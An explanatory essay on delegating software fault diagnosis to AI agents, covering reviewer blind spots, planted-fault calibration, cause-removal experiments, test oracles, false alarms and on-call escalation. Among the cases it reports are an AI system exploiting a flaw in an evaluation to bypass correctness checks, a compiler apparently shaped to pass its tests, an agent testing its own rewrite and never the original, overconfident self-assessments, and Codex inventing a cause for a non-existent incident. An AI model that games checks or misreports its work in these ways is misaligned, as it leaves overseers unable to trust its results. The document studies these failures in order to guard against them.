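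Lu and colleagues score a judge by subtracting the solver's overall accuracy from the accuracy of the answers the judge accepts. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers. If the judge also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones because they resemble its own, the gain is only 6 points. On average, models gained most from a judge from a different model family and least from judging themselves.

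The strongest reasoning models in the study gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models had already checked their answers while solving the problems. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If so, a second check by the same model may mostly repeat the first.

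All three studies used models that are now at least a year old, and none involved debugging. They make it likely that current models share blind spots, but they don't give a value of r for diagnosing software.

### Same-model and cross-model review

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer by using planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Across 900 sessions, Opus and three models from OpenAI and Google looked for the errors.

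Two reviews by Opus, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised the share to 56.7%.

The gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability, though, rather than its difference from Opus. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 errors for which Song could make the comparison, and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that could easily be chance. To separate the effects of ability and difference, Song would have needed a second model equal to Opus in ability.

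We can estimate r from Song's counts. Opus found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Opus also found, so neither found the other 65. If their misses had been unrelated, both models would have missed about 54 of the same errors. The joint-miss formula gives an r of about 0.31 for these counts, so the two models clearly shared some blind spots, but far from all of them.

The data have weaknesses. In three rounds of fresh reviews, Opus found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the round with 56. Even so, the mixed pair found at least 44.7% of the errors in every combination of rounds, while the Opus pair found at most 42.7%. An automatic matcher scored the reviews, and it could credit a review that pointed to the right line but gave the wrong explanation. Song also could not trace the Opus reviews to the model's raw output, and dropped one round of self-review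 because its origin was doubtful.

The outside models raised their own kind of false alarm. About 9% of their wrong reports seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, mostly claims that a feature or tool in Opus's work didn't exist. On the ten programs, Opus scored higher overall than any outside model because it raised fewer false alarms, but the outside models did better on the tutorials. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they give no reason to think that an outside model is always better at reading code.

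*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a poor match can turn out. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems, then reviewed their own programs and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run anything, and had to submit a final program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Programs that passed | Failures the review fixed | Working programs it broke | Cost per problem |
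|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |

The models' difference in ability explains most of this. Opus improved GPT-5.5's programs, but the pair never did better than Opus alone, which cost half as much. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's programs, it repaired three of the ten failures, no more than Opus repaired on its own, and broke thirteen programs that had worked. Adding GPT-5.5 to get a second opinion on Opus's programs would therefore have cost more and made the software worse.

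GPT-5.5 also repaired 21 of its own 33 failures in a fresh session, so self-review can help, at least for a model that makes many mistakes on the first attempt. The result for Opus fits Lu and colleagues' finding that strong models gain little from checking their own work.

The thirteen broken programs are partly a result of the rules, which required the reviewer to submit a program without running it. Each mistaken objection could therefore become a new fault. A diagnostician is less exposed to this risk if it must make the failure disappear and then bring it back before anyone accepts its explanation.

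### What the reviewer compares the code with

Zietsman (2026) argues that switching models does not solve the main problem, because without a written specification, a reviewing model from any company can only check the code against itself. If that were strictly true, a reviewer without a specification would find only contradictions.

Zietsman's own tests show that it isn't strictly true. In the first, Claude reviewed five functions with textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error in page numbers, and found all five bugs in every run without a specification. A model was trained on thousands of functions that split a list into pages, so it can infer what this one is probably for and, in effect, compare the code with common practice.

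The argument holds up better in cases that common practice doesn't cover. In another test, Zietsman planted bugs that break the rules of a particular trade and had four AI tools each review every function five times. One function swapped the fuel reserves that jets and piston aircraft must carry. Gemini caught this every time. Claude missed it every time and stated the swapped values as the official rule. Another function broke the medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be a patient's main diagnosis. All four tools missed this bug in all five runs.

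Another company's model helped with the fuel rule because its training happened to cover that rule. No available model helped with the medical rule, and none could be expected to know a policy that exists only inside one company. For such faults, somebody has to write the rule down, and later checks can then end with a comparison against the written rule. The tests are tiny, and Zietsman chose the bugs to illustrate these gaps, so the results show that the gaps exist but not how common they are.

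Unlike review, diagnosis begins with a failure. A diagnostician that considers separate shuffling harmless still has to explain the invented company's drop in accuracy, which may lead it to run the loader and inspect the output. Shared blind spots therefore probably do less damage in diagnosis than in review, though none of these experiments measured the difference. The advantage disappears for faults that nobody has noticed yet.

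The Claude Code incident supports the view that the evidence a reviewer sees can matter as much as the choice of model. When Opus 4.7 found the bug that Opus 4.6 missed, Anthropic had given the review tool the code repositories needed for full context. The bug arose from the interaction of three parts of the system: the program that manages the agent's context, the interface to the model and the model's extended reasoning. A reviewer that saw only one part would have been unlikely to find it. Anthropic responded by letting its review tool read additional repositories.

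The newer model that found the bug came from the same developer as the older one. But this is only one bug, and Anthropic does not say which AI system, if any, wrote the faulty change, or how many times it ran each model. We therefore can't tell from this incident whether the builder and reviewer shared a blind spot.

The builder's comments, its summary of the change and the conversation in which it wrote the code are extra evidence, but they can mislead a diagnostician. If it reads the comment "shuffle messages and labels separately for speed; order does not matter here" before it looks at the data, it may adopt the builder's mistake.

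The evidence for withholding this account is thin. In Song's experiment, Opus scored about the same whether it reviewed a piece in a fresh session or in the conversation where it had written it. The two kinds of review shared about 60% of their findings, as much as repeated reviews of the same kind did. The fresh sessions also lacked the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once. The clearest result was that Opus scored significantly worse when asked for a second review in the same conversation than when it started afresh.

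The requirements are separate from the builder's account, and Song also tried withholding them from the outside models. The two weaker models' scores rose by 2 to 3 points and GPT-5.4's did not change, but Song did not test whether the rises were statistically significant. Zietsman found the opposite effect by accident in an early run, where descriptions inside the code stated the rule each function should follow. The reviewer could just compare the code with the rule, so Zietsman had to remove the descriptions to get a fair test.

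It is sensible to give the diagnostician the original instructions and the raw evidence, and to show it the builder's account only after it has committed to an explanation. If the two explanations conflict, the point where they differ is a good one to test with an experiment.

### What to change, and what it costs

A fresh session with the builder's own model is the cheapest option. It cost 12 to 16 cents on Xiang and colleagues' small programs, though a real investigation costs far more. The model starts without the earlier conversation and gets a second chance to catch its careless mistakes. A fresh session can't supply facts the model never learned, and it may help strong models little. If the builder's model is also the best one available, a fresh session with it may still work better than using a different, weaker model.

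Another developer's model brings different knowledge, but using it requires a second contract, produces more false alarms and often means sending the code to another company. The company should put ability first when choosing a second model. If the main diagnostician misses 20% of faults, and the r of 0.31 from Song's data is a rough guide, adding a model that also misses 20% would reduce the share of faults that both miss to about 9%. Adding a model that misses half of all faults would reduce it only to about 16%, and people would also have to sort through that model's wrong reports. If the company uses a weaker model anyway, it should treat the model's reports as leads to test and not let it change the code.

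Disagreement between two diagnosticians is useful in itself. Knight and Leveson describe a flap-control system on the Airbus A310 that ran two different programs and disconnected itself if their results differed by more than a set amount, without having to determine which program was right. A company can likewise send a case to a person whenever two diagnoses conflict, which takes staff time but no extra modelling. This will not catch cases where both diagnosticians name the same wrong cause.

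Before paying for a second model, a company should probably try giving the first one other evidence, such as neighbouring repositories, the logs of the machine that failed first, or the raw model output from before the program wrote it to a file. This evidence can help regardless of how the diagnostician was trained. However, engineers have to record the data before the failure happens, the company has to store it and provide access, and more material takes longer to search. When a fault arises between components, another diagnostician with the same partial evidence is not a good substitute for this additional data.

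Using a different method comes closest to what Littlewood and Miller recommend. Two models that both read the loader's code may both decide that separate shuffling is fine. An agent could instead replace every label with a copy of its message's number, run the loader, and count how many pairs still match. The result doesn't depend on any judgment about shuffling. The agent should use the file from the week of the failure, because the file has to be large enough to trigger the fault. Another method is to search the version history for the change that caused the drop, which requires no theory of the fault.

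According to *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000), the value of combining methods depends on how good each one is and how their results depend on one another. A second method adds little if it is a test that the same model writes from the same misunderstanding. Experiments also take computing time, and there may be no quick experiment for some faults, such as a harmful setting that shows its effect only after a week of training.

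A person is the most expensive choice and sometimes the only one that works. A professional medical coder would know the rule that all four tools missed, and Anthropic finally found its bugs through user reports. People can share blind spots too, as the 27 students did, and human reviewers had also passed the Claude Code bug. Asking people narrow questions makes the best use of their time. For example, an employee who has never read the loader can still say at once whether a label must stay with its message.

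Companies can also measure the overlap themselves by having every candidate diagnose a set of past faults with known causes, then counting the faults that both members of a pair missed. Thirty faults are too few to distinguish unrelated misses from correlated ones reliably. If each candidate misses 20%, both would miss about one of the same faults if their misses were unrelated, and three or four if r were 0.5. With 200 faults, the expected counts are 8 and 24.

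## Checking a diagnosis without an endless chain of checkers

Even a well-chosen diagnostician can be wrong. If the company has another AI system check the diagnosis, that system needs checking too. To end this chain, the company needs a check based on more than another system's opinion.

### The experimenters' regress

Physicists ran into a similar problem in the early 1970s. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland had built a detector from a large aluminium bar isolated from its surroundings, and in 1969 he announced that it was picking up about seven bursts of gravitational waves a day. Six other experiments found none. To decide who was right, physicists had to know which detectors worked, but they couldn't tell which ones worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect.

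The sociologist Harry Collins named this the experimenters' regress in *Changing Order* (1985). He thought that no formal test could show that a detector was working, and that the physicists settled the argument by a kind of negotiation in which careers and reputations played a part. The company has the same problem. To know whether a diagnostician is good, it has to know whether the diagnoses are right, but it needs a good diagnostician to find that out.

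The physicist Allan Franklin replied that people can calibrate an instrument on something they already understand. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them in the results. Neither Weber nor his critics could find such pulses using his method of analysis. This account comes from *Experiment in Physics* (1998), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Franklin wrote with Slobodan Perović, so it is one side's version of the dispute.

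Collins argues that calibration didn't have to settle the matter, because Weber could have denied that an artificial pulse behaves like a gravitational wave. He does not say that Weber's critics were irrational. According to a seminar handout by Feiten, one researcher did raise this objection. An electrical pulse pushes on one end of the bar, while a gravitational wave acts on all of it, so this researcher tried to calibrate a detector with a small rotating bar instead. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) looks for common ground and concludes that the experiments alone may not have forced an end to the dispute, but that the experts' credibility also gave people reasons for trust.

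Collins accepts that the regress does little harm where success is easy to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* quotes him on a type of laser that was very hard to build. A working one could vaporise concrete, so nobody argued about whether it worked. Success is just as easy to see in many software repairs. If a program scores 0.017 when it should score about 0.95, everyone can see whether a repair has restored the score. The difficult cases are more like Weber's bar, because people can't be sure of the measurement either.

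### Calibrating on planted faults

The company can test the diagnostician with seeded faults. It plants a fault in a system, gives the broken system to the diagnostician and compares the diagnosis with what it planted, so nobody has to judge the explanation on its merits. Some of the test systems should have no fault, so that the company can measure how often the diagnostician invents one.

Collins's objection applies here too, since a planted fault may not behave like a natural one. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, did worse on BuggyMLE's more realistic faults, and Wu and colleagues found that harder programs didn't fully explain the difference. Among programs that contained both kinds of fault, Sonnet 5 removed 10 of 46 realistic faults and 15 of 49 others in the five-fault version, and 12 of 93 realistic faults and 29 of 104 others in the ten-fault version. Across both versions, it removed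 about 23% of all these faults but only 16% of the realistic ones. A company that calibrated on the whole mixture would overestimate how many faults the model would remove if its natural faults resembled the realistic group.

Realism ratings don't capture every difference, since a natural fault like the one in the loader may also do nothing for months.

Past faults made by a company's own AI builder are a better test of the diagnostician than planted faults, but there may be few of them. If the diagnostician does about as well on both, the planted faults are probably a fair substitute.

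Calibration gives the company a success rate. If the diagnostician is right 78% of the time, the company still doesn't know whether today's diagnosis is right. To find out, the company has to test that diagnosis.

### Removing the cause and putting it back

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people trust microscopes partly because they can interfere with the specimen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his examples include staining a cell and injecting fluid into it. If the cell changes as expected, the observer has reason to trust both the microscope and the observation. An agent can interfere with a failed system in much the same way.

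The check begins by removing the suspected cause and changing nothing else. In the invented company, the agent makes the loader shuffle messages and labels together and retrains the model on the same week's data, and accuracy returns to 91%. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, but accuracy may have varied by chance between the two training runs, or the edit may have made up for a fault somewhere else.

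The agent then adds only the suspected cause, separate shuffling, to a version of the pipeline that is known to work. If accuracy drops to 84% again, separate shuffling is enough on its own to produce the failure with this week's data.

Some symptom fixes pass both of these tests. Suppose the agent blames the large file. Removing the file restores accuracy, and putting it back lowers accuracy again. The file contributes to the failure, but nothing is wrong with the file itself.

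To separate the two explanations, the agent needs a test that hasn't been run and for which they predict different results. If the file is corrupt, other large files should load correctly. If the loader is at fault, joining several old files that used to load correctly into one large file should mix up their labels. The agent can build such a file, run the loader and count the mismatched pairs in a few minutes, without training anything. It should write the prediction down first, because it is easy to adjust an explanation to fit a known result.

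Agents may skip even the simplest part of this. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, 300 short programs to review and permission to run them. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of those, it first replaced the program with its own rewrite and ran only the rewrite. It ran the original program unmodified once.

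A working rewrite doesn't show that the original was broken, and the agent rejected 26 of the 143 correct programs. People who delegate a diagnosis should therefore ask to see the system fail before the repair as well as work after it.

### Testing many changes in two passes

A real system has usually changed in many places since it last worked. To find the changes that matter, an agent can use the two-pass procedure that Wu and colleagues used to sort their planted changes. Suppose the invented company's pipeline from before the spring scores 91% on this week's data, and five changes separate it from the current pipeline. The accuracy figures below are also invented.

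| Change | First pass: undo changes in the current pipeline | Second pass: add this change alone to the old pipeline | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| New learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) | Undone first, accuracy 84.1% | 91.2% | No effect |
| Separate shuffling | Undone as well, accuracy 90.9% | 84.0% | Causes the failure |
| Messages cut to 50 words | Not undone | 89.4% | Harmful |
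| Larger model | Not undone | 92.5% | Helpful |
| New log format | Not undone | Not run | Untested |

In the first pass, the agent ranks the changes by how much they are likely to matter, so a change to the labels comes before a change to the logs. It then undoes them one at a time in that order, leaving each one undone and rerunning the pipeline after each, until the score returns to its normal range. Wu and colleagues define this range as the working program's average score plus or minus three standard deviations, or plus or minus about 1% if they haven't measured how much the score varies.

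In the example, the first pass ends with two changes undone, which doesn't show whether both mattered. It also never reaches the shortened messages, because the larger model makes up for the harm they do.

The second pass deals with both problems. Each time, the agent starts from the working version, adds one change and runs the pipeline. It classes the change as harmful if the score falls below the normal range or the program crashes, as helpful if the score rises above the range, and otherwise as having no effect. When the agent reaches its limit on runs, it marks the remaining changes as untested.

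This procedure avoids an endless chain of checkers because nobody has to trust the agent's opinion of any change. The agent's judgement affects only the order in which changes are tested, and a bad order wastes runs but can't make a harmless change look harmful. Wu and colleagues also clear saved results before they start, so that an old output isn't mistaken for a new one, and drop any change that appears in the planting agent's record but not in the code.

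The choice of score still matters a great deal. Of the 97 planted changes that had no material effect on the test score, 94 affected either no score or only the validation score. An agent that checked only the validation score might have blamed some of them for a failure they didn't cause.

If two changes do harm only in combination, undoing either one in the first pass restores the score, but applying either one alone in the second pass does not reproduce the failure. An agent that sees this pattern should look for a combination, for example with delta debugging.

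Chance can also mislead an agent that tests many changes. If scores follow a bell curve, a harmless change falls below the three-standard-deviation limit about once in 740 runs, so an agent that tested 1,000 harmless changes would wrongly blame one or two of them on average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, particle physicists in the 1960s plotted so many graphs each year that three-standard-deviation bumps were likely to appear by chance, so they raised their informal standard for a new particle to four standard deviations. An agent can instead simply repeat the runs that matter.

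The second pass also needs a working version. If an AI-built system has never worked, the agent may have to write a small, simple version of the suspect part and put the fault into that.

### How much each test adds

A calculation with assumed figures shows how much these tests can be worth. Suppose a diagnosis has a 78% chance of being right, about the pass rate of GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's debugging evaluation. Suppose also that removing the suspected cause restores the metric for 95% of right diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones, and that putting the cause back reproduces the failure for 90% of right diagnoses and 5% of the wrong ones that got this far. Out of 1,000 diagnoses:

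| | Right | Wrong | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 780 | 220 | 78% |
| Removing the cause restores the metric | 741 | 44 | 94.4% |
| Putting it back also reproduces the failure | 667 | 2 | 99.7% |

The last figure depends heavily on the 5%. A wrong diagnosis that has already restored the metric may well be a symptom fix, like removing the large file, and symptom fixes often pass the second test too. If half of the surviving wrong diagnoses reproduced the failure, rather than 5%, the final figure would be 96.8%. Testing a new prediction could then raise it. If the prediction came true, and such predictions did so for 90% of right diagnoses and 10% of wrong ones, the figure would rise to 99.6%.

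The 20% figure may also be too low for a system with several faults, because a metric can recover while some bugs remain. If 60% of wrong diagnoses restored the metric, passing the first test would raise the probability that the diagnosis is correct to only about 85%.

Suppose the company runs no experiment and instead asks a second model to read the diagnosis. A reader with the same blind spots as the first model might approve 95% of right diagnoses and 90% of wrong ones. Its approval would raise the probability that the diagnosis is right from 78% to 78.9%. Approval from five such readers would raise it only to about 82%, even if their mistakes were otherwise unrelated. They all look at the same code and the same argument, whereas an experiment produces a new result. Reading the first model's account of how it reached the diagnosis doesn't help much either, because a model's written reasoning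 is weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

### Where the right answers come from

All of these tests require a way to tell a right result from a wrong one, which software testers call a test oracle. Many programs have no oracle that is both reliable and easy to use. This is known as the oracle problem, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr and colleagues, reviews the research on it. A crash needs hardly any oracle, since it is nearly always wrong. For other failures, testers can compare the output with a written specification, an older version of the program or another program that does the same job.

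They can also use a rule for how two outputs should relate. For example, changing the order of the test messages should not change the category each message gets. When none of these checks is available, a person has to judge the output.

If the builder also wrote the tests, the tests are likely to miss the same errors the builder missed. The company therefore needs an *independent reference*, a source of correct answers that comes from neither the builder nor the diagnostician.

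Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project in which 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

The agents had worked well in parallel while there were many separate failing tests. When they moved on to the kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. In gu-log's retelling, *Anthropic Sent 16 Claudes to Build a C Compiler* (2026), Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random. The new compiler handled the few that were left. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled those files correctly. If it didn't, the agents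 could keep dividing the files to find the one that caused the failure.

GCC supplied parts that people already had good reason to trust, and the kernel either ran or didn't, so no one had to judge an explanation of what was wrong with the compiler. The same arrangement would work for a training pipeline if an older version still exists. The agent can run most of the steps with the old code and one or two with the new code, and see which new step brings the failure back.

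A reference only covers the cases that someone tries. Modular, a company that makes software for running AI models, reviewed the same compiler and found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests instead of handling C programs in general. It expects the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite. GCC could help find faults in those programs too, but only once somebody compiled them.

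A specification can state rules for some cases that no test includes, but it can also be wrong. Farrag found a programming task to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The task's example gives 4 for an input of 5, but 4 factorial is 24, which is not divisible by 5.

### When the measure is faulty

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes code for graphics processors, and reported that it made common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that some of the fastest code did not do the work properly. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

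Removing and restoring changes would not have revealed this, because the same faulty evaluation would have shown the same improvement each time the agent put the clever code back. This is the case that resembles Weber's bar, since the result and the instrument are both in doubt at once.

Code that tests programs can be broken for years without anyone noticing. Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a widely used set of programming problems, comes with tests for each answer. Farrag found that in a version researchers released for studying code review, the testing code defined its checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass. All 533 programs labelled correct had passed, and so had 252 labelled buggy. When Farrag ran the checks, 507 of the programs labelled correct passed and none of those labelled buggy did.

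This sort of fault takes little work to find, so the regress doesn't return with a separate checker for every measure. The company can give the test a program that is certainly wrong and see whether the test rejects it. One buggy program would have exposed the unused checks, provided it loaded, and code that returns nonsense very quickly might have exposed Sakana's flaw. Testers should do this before they rely on any measure, and again after an AI system has changed it.

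The method won't help if the measure shares a mistake with the program. Farrag found a problem where the reference solution in a stricter set of tests had the same defect as the program it was meant to check, so the two agreed perfectly. The defect could be found only by comparing them with the written requirement, and a person or model had to think of an input that would reveal it.

### False alarms from AI reviewers

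A checker can also reject correct work. Farrag measured how often six AI models did this when reviewing short Python and Java programs against written requirements. The models gave either a verdict alone or a verdict with an explanation of the problem and a proposed fix.

| | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected, original labels after an audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
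| Correct programs rejected, labels corrected further | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Buggy programs accepted, labels corrected further | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Asking for more detail therefore produced more false alarms and made little difference to how many bugs the models caught. The extra detail was useful when there was a real bug. Other models, acting as judges, found that 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections identified the planted defect. The proposed fix passed the tests in 93.1% of those reviews, but only 85.1% on the strictest tests.

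The programs were short and came with clear requirements, so these figures are probably much better than a company would get from a reviewer of a large system. Farrag was repeating an experiment by Jin and Chen, in which false alarms rose by an average of 18.8 percentage points. Farrag found an average rise of 5.4 points using the same programs and scoring. Both the models and their settings had changed, so it isn't clear which caused the difference.

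Even if a reviewer rarely rejects correct programs, most of its alarms can be false when real faults are rare. If 10 of 100 programs were buggy, a review with explanations would reject about 9.9 buggy programs and 5.3 correct ones, so roughly a third of its alarms would be false. If only one in 100 were buggy, the same rates would make about 85% of the alarms false. The explanations would probably sound much alike in both cases. Acting on a false alarm can also do damage. When a reviewer rejected a program that still counted as correct after the further checks, 28.9% of the proposed fixes failed the tests or didn't run.

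When Farrag corrected the labels, the false-alarm rate fell sharply because the reviewers had often been right. Repeated checks found real defects in 79 programs that had been labeled correct. Many appeared only with unusual inputs, such as very large or negative numbers. In one round, Farrag confirmed 39 more defective programs, and a reviewer had already identified the defect in 29 of them.

The deciding evidence in these disputes was an input on which the program gave a wrong answer. Anybody can run the program on such an input and compare the result with the requirement, without trusting either the reviewer or the label. A company should likewise ask an AI checker for a failing input. A checker that objects to a diagnosis should name an experiment whose result would differ if the objection were correct.

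Ordinary examples are much less useful for this. When Farrag showed the reviewers the results of running the programs on the examples printed in the requirements, the rate of false alarms fell by 1.5 percentage points on the audited labels, and there was no clear change with the further corrections. A better model seems to help more. On the audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly rejected 3.8% of correct programs when it also had to explain and fix, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

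### Failures that are rare or too costly to repeat

Suppose a service fails in one run out of 200. An engineer applies a repair, runs the service 30 times and sees no failure. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because all 30 runs would succeed 86% of the time without it (0.995³⁰). To bring this chance below 5%, the engineer would need 598 successful runs.

A diagnosis that identifies what triggers the failure can make the repair much quicker to test. Suppose the diagnosis is that the failure occurs only when two messages arrive within the same millisecond. The engineer can send them that way on purpose, and perhaps half of the runs then fail. Ten successful runs under the same conditions after the repair would be strong evidence that it worked, because an unrepaired service would pass all ten only about once in 1,000 tries. The high failure rate before the repair is also evidence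 for the diagnosis, since forcing the real trigger should make failures more common. If the service keeps working when the engineer forces the supposed trigger, the diagnosis is probably wrong or incomplete.

For some failures, nobody can do this. A training run may take weeks on thousands of processors, and the company won't repeat it twice to confirm a diagnosis. The agent can still test parts of the run, for instance by loading a day's data with the old code and the new code and comparing the results. It can also repeat the run with a smaller model and less data, but this may not reproduce a fault that depends on size, as the one in the loader did.

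Scientists often can't repeat what they study either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how researchers argued by elimination that there were electrical discharges in Saturn's rings, where they could not intervene to test the idea. They showed that faults in data transmission, lightning, dust and the environment around Saturn could not explain the signals, and two spacecraft had recorded the same thing. An agent can similarly use the logs of a failed run to rule out rival causes. But it may settle on the wrong cause if its list of rivals is incomplete, and models tend to stop looking for rivals too early.

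If the logs don't show which of two explanations is right, the company has to rely on judgement, and there is some evidence that AI models are poor at this sort of judgement. In "TASTE" (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between the two proposals in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing at random.

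Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in "GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE..." (November 2026) and found that they did no better, with two near chance and one below it. The test is limited evidence about diagnosis, because it asks models to choose between research proposals and its labels are experts' opinions. Still, these models are very good at tasks where they can run something and get a score, and that skill doesn't seem to carry over to questions where they can't. A diagnosis that no one can test should therefore stay marked as untested, however many models agree with it.

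## Deciding which diagnoses to delegate and what people must still know

A company that uses an agent for diagnosis has to decide which failures the agent may handle alone and when it must call a person. Engineers already take turns being on call, and an alarm pages whoever is on duty, at night if necessary. In August 2026, two software engineers published opposing views on how agents should affect this arrangement.

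### Two views of agents on call

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), Boris Tane argues that agents should be the first to respond to every alarm. Companies set their alarms to go off rarely, he says, because an engineer's time is expensive. An agent is cheap enough that it could run thousands of checks, investigate a 3% rise in the response time of the slowest requests, dismiss false alarms and repair what it can. It would page an engineer only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already collected. Tane also thinks every investigation should end in a proposed code change that the engineer only has to approve or reject. He is building a product for this, so he has a commercial interest in the approach.

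Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replied a day later. He expects some teams to do what Tane proposes and their agents to repair many failures, but he worries about the complicated failure that the agents can't handle. Tane assumes that an agent will then page someone, whereas Hochstein fears that it will attempt a repair, make things worse and try again. The people who finally join would have to understand the original failure and everything the agents had done since, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

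Hochstein sees such agents as very complex control automation and argues that the unexpected behaviour of control systems contributes to the worst failures. One of his examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots in two fatal crashes. He doesn't expect better models to solve this, because their behaviour may become more complex without becoming more human. But his post is a forecast and gives no data on how often agents make an outage worse.

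Both writers expect agents to resolve most routine failures. They disagree about whether an agent will recognize when it can't fix a failure. In Tane's diagram of the process, the agent itself answers the question "Can it fix it?"

### Whether an agent knows when it is wrong

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 coding problems that needed changes to about four files on average. A second agent running on the same model then read each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was right.

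| Model | Average estimate | Solutions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates hardly separated good solutions from bad ones. This is a bigger problem than overconfidence, which a company could correct by scaling the estimates down. Given one right and one wrong solution at random, the second agent rated the right one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, while guessing would give 50%. A company that sent the low-confidence cases to people would be choosing them almost at random.

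Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of its attempts, but it fell about as far in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. Agreement between models didn't help either. Before the work started, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of the problems, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Telling the second agent to look for bugs worked better. The share of wrong solutions that it rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. Claude and Gemini may also have become better at ranking right solutions above wrong ones, but the gains were small enough to be due to chance. GPT just gave every solution a lower estimate.

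These models are about a year old, and the second agents could read the code but not run it. Current agents that can run experiments probably judge themselves better, but the decision to call a person still shouldn't depend on an agent's stated confidence.

An agent may also explain a failure that never happened. In *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study, someone asked OpenAI's Codex for the root cause of a non-existent incident. Codex found connection errors in an online shop's logs and blamed them on a restart 74 minutes earlier.

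Tane suggests a two-week trial in which the company picks its noisiest alarm, lets an agent post its findings before any engineer looks, and counts how often the engineers conclude anything that the agent didn't. The trial takes little effort and is worth running, but it mostly tests the agent on familiar failures. If one alarm in 200 signals a new kind of failure and the alarm goes off 100 times in the two weeks, there is a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) that the trial includes no new kind of failure. Engineers who have read the agent's findings may also just agree with them. It would be better to have the engineers write down their own conclusions before reading the agent's, and to add past failures that nobody recognised at the time.

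A company can also write down when the agent must page someone, rather than rely on the agent's self-assessment. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that is the first responder to failures in the company's system for building and testing code. Under one sample rule, the agent must page the engineer if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known deployment. Other sensible triggers are a repair that doesn't return the measurement to normal, a time limit that runs out, and two leading explanations that no available test can distinguish.

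### Four questions for each class of failure

These triggers apply to cases that are already going badly. A company can also sort its failures in advance by asking, for each class, whether someone can test the cause, whether someone can undo the action, how much harm delay would do, and whether the diagnostician depends on the system that failed.

If an agent can show that a failure stops when it removes the suspected cause and returns when it puts the cause back, nobody has to trust its opinion. This test is often impossible in a live service, so the agent should be free to give no answer there. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates incidents at Meta. It identified the exact root cause in 45% of scored cases and gave a useful direction in 60%. Ghosh and colleagues consider a plausible but unsupported answer worse than none, because it diverts engineers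 who would otherwise have kept looking. They therefore require the agent to abstain when it has too little evidence, and they leave repairs to people.

Whether someone can undo an action matters as much as whether the diagnosis is right. In one of Anthropic's examples, 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude traced this to a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on or off, and said the flag was safe to switch back. An engineer asked a colleague to switch it, and three minutes later Claude confirmed the error rate was back to normal. If Claude had been wrong, the colleague could have turned the flag on again.

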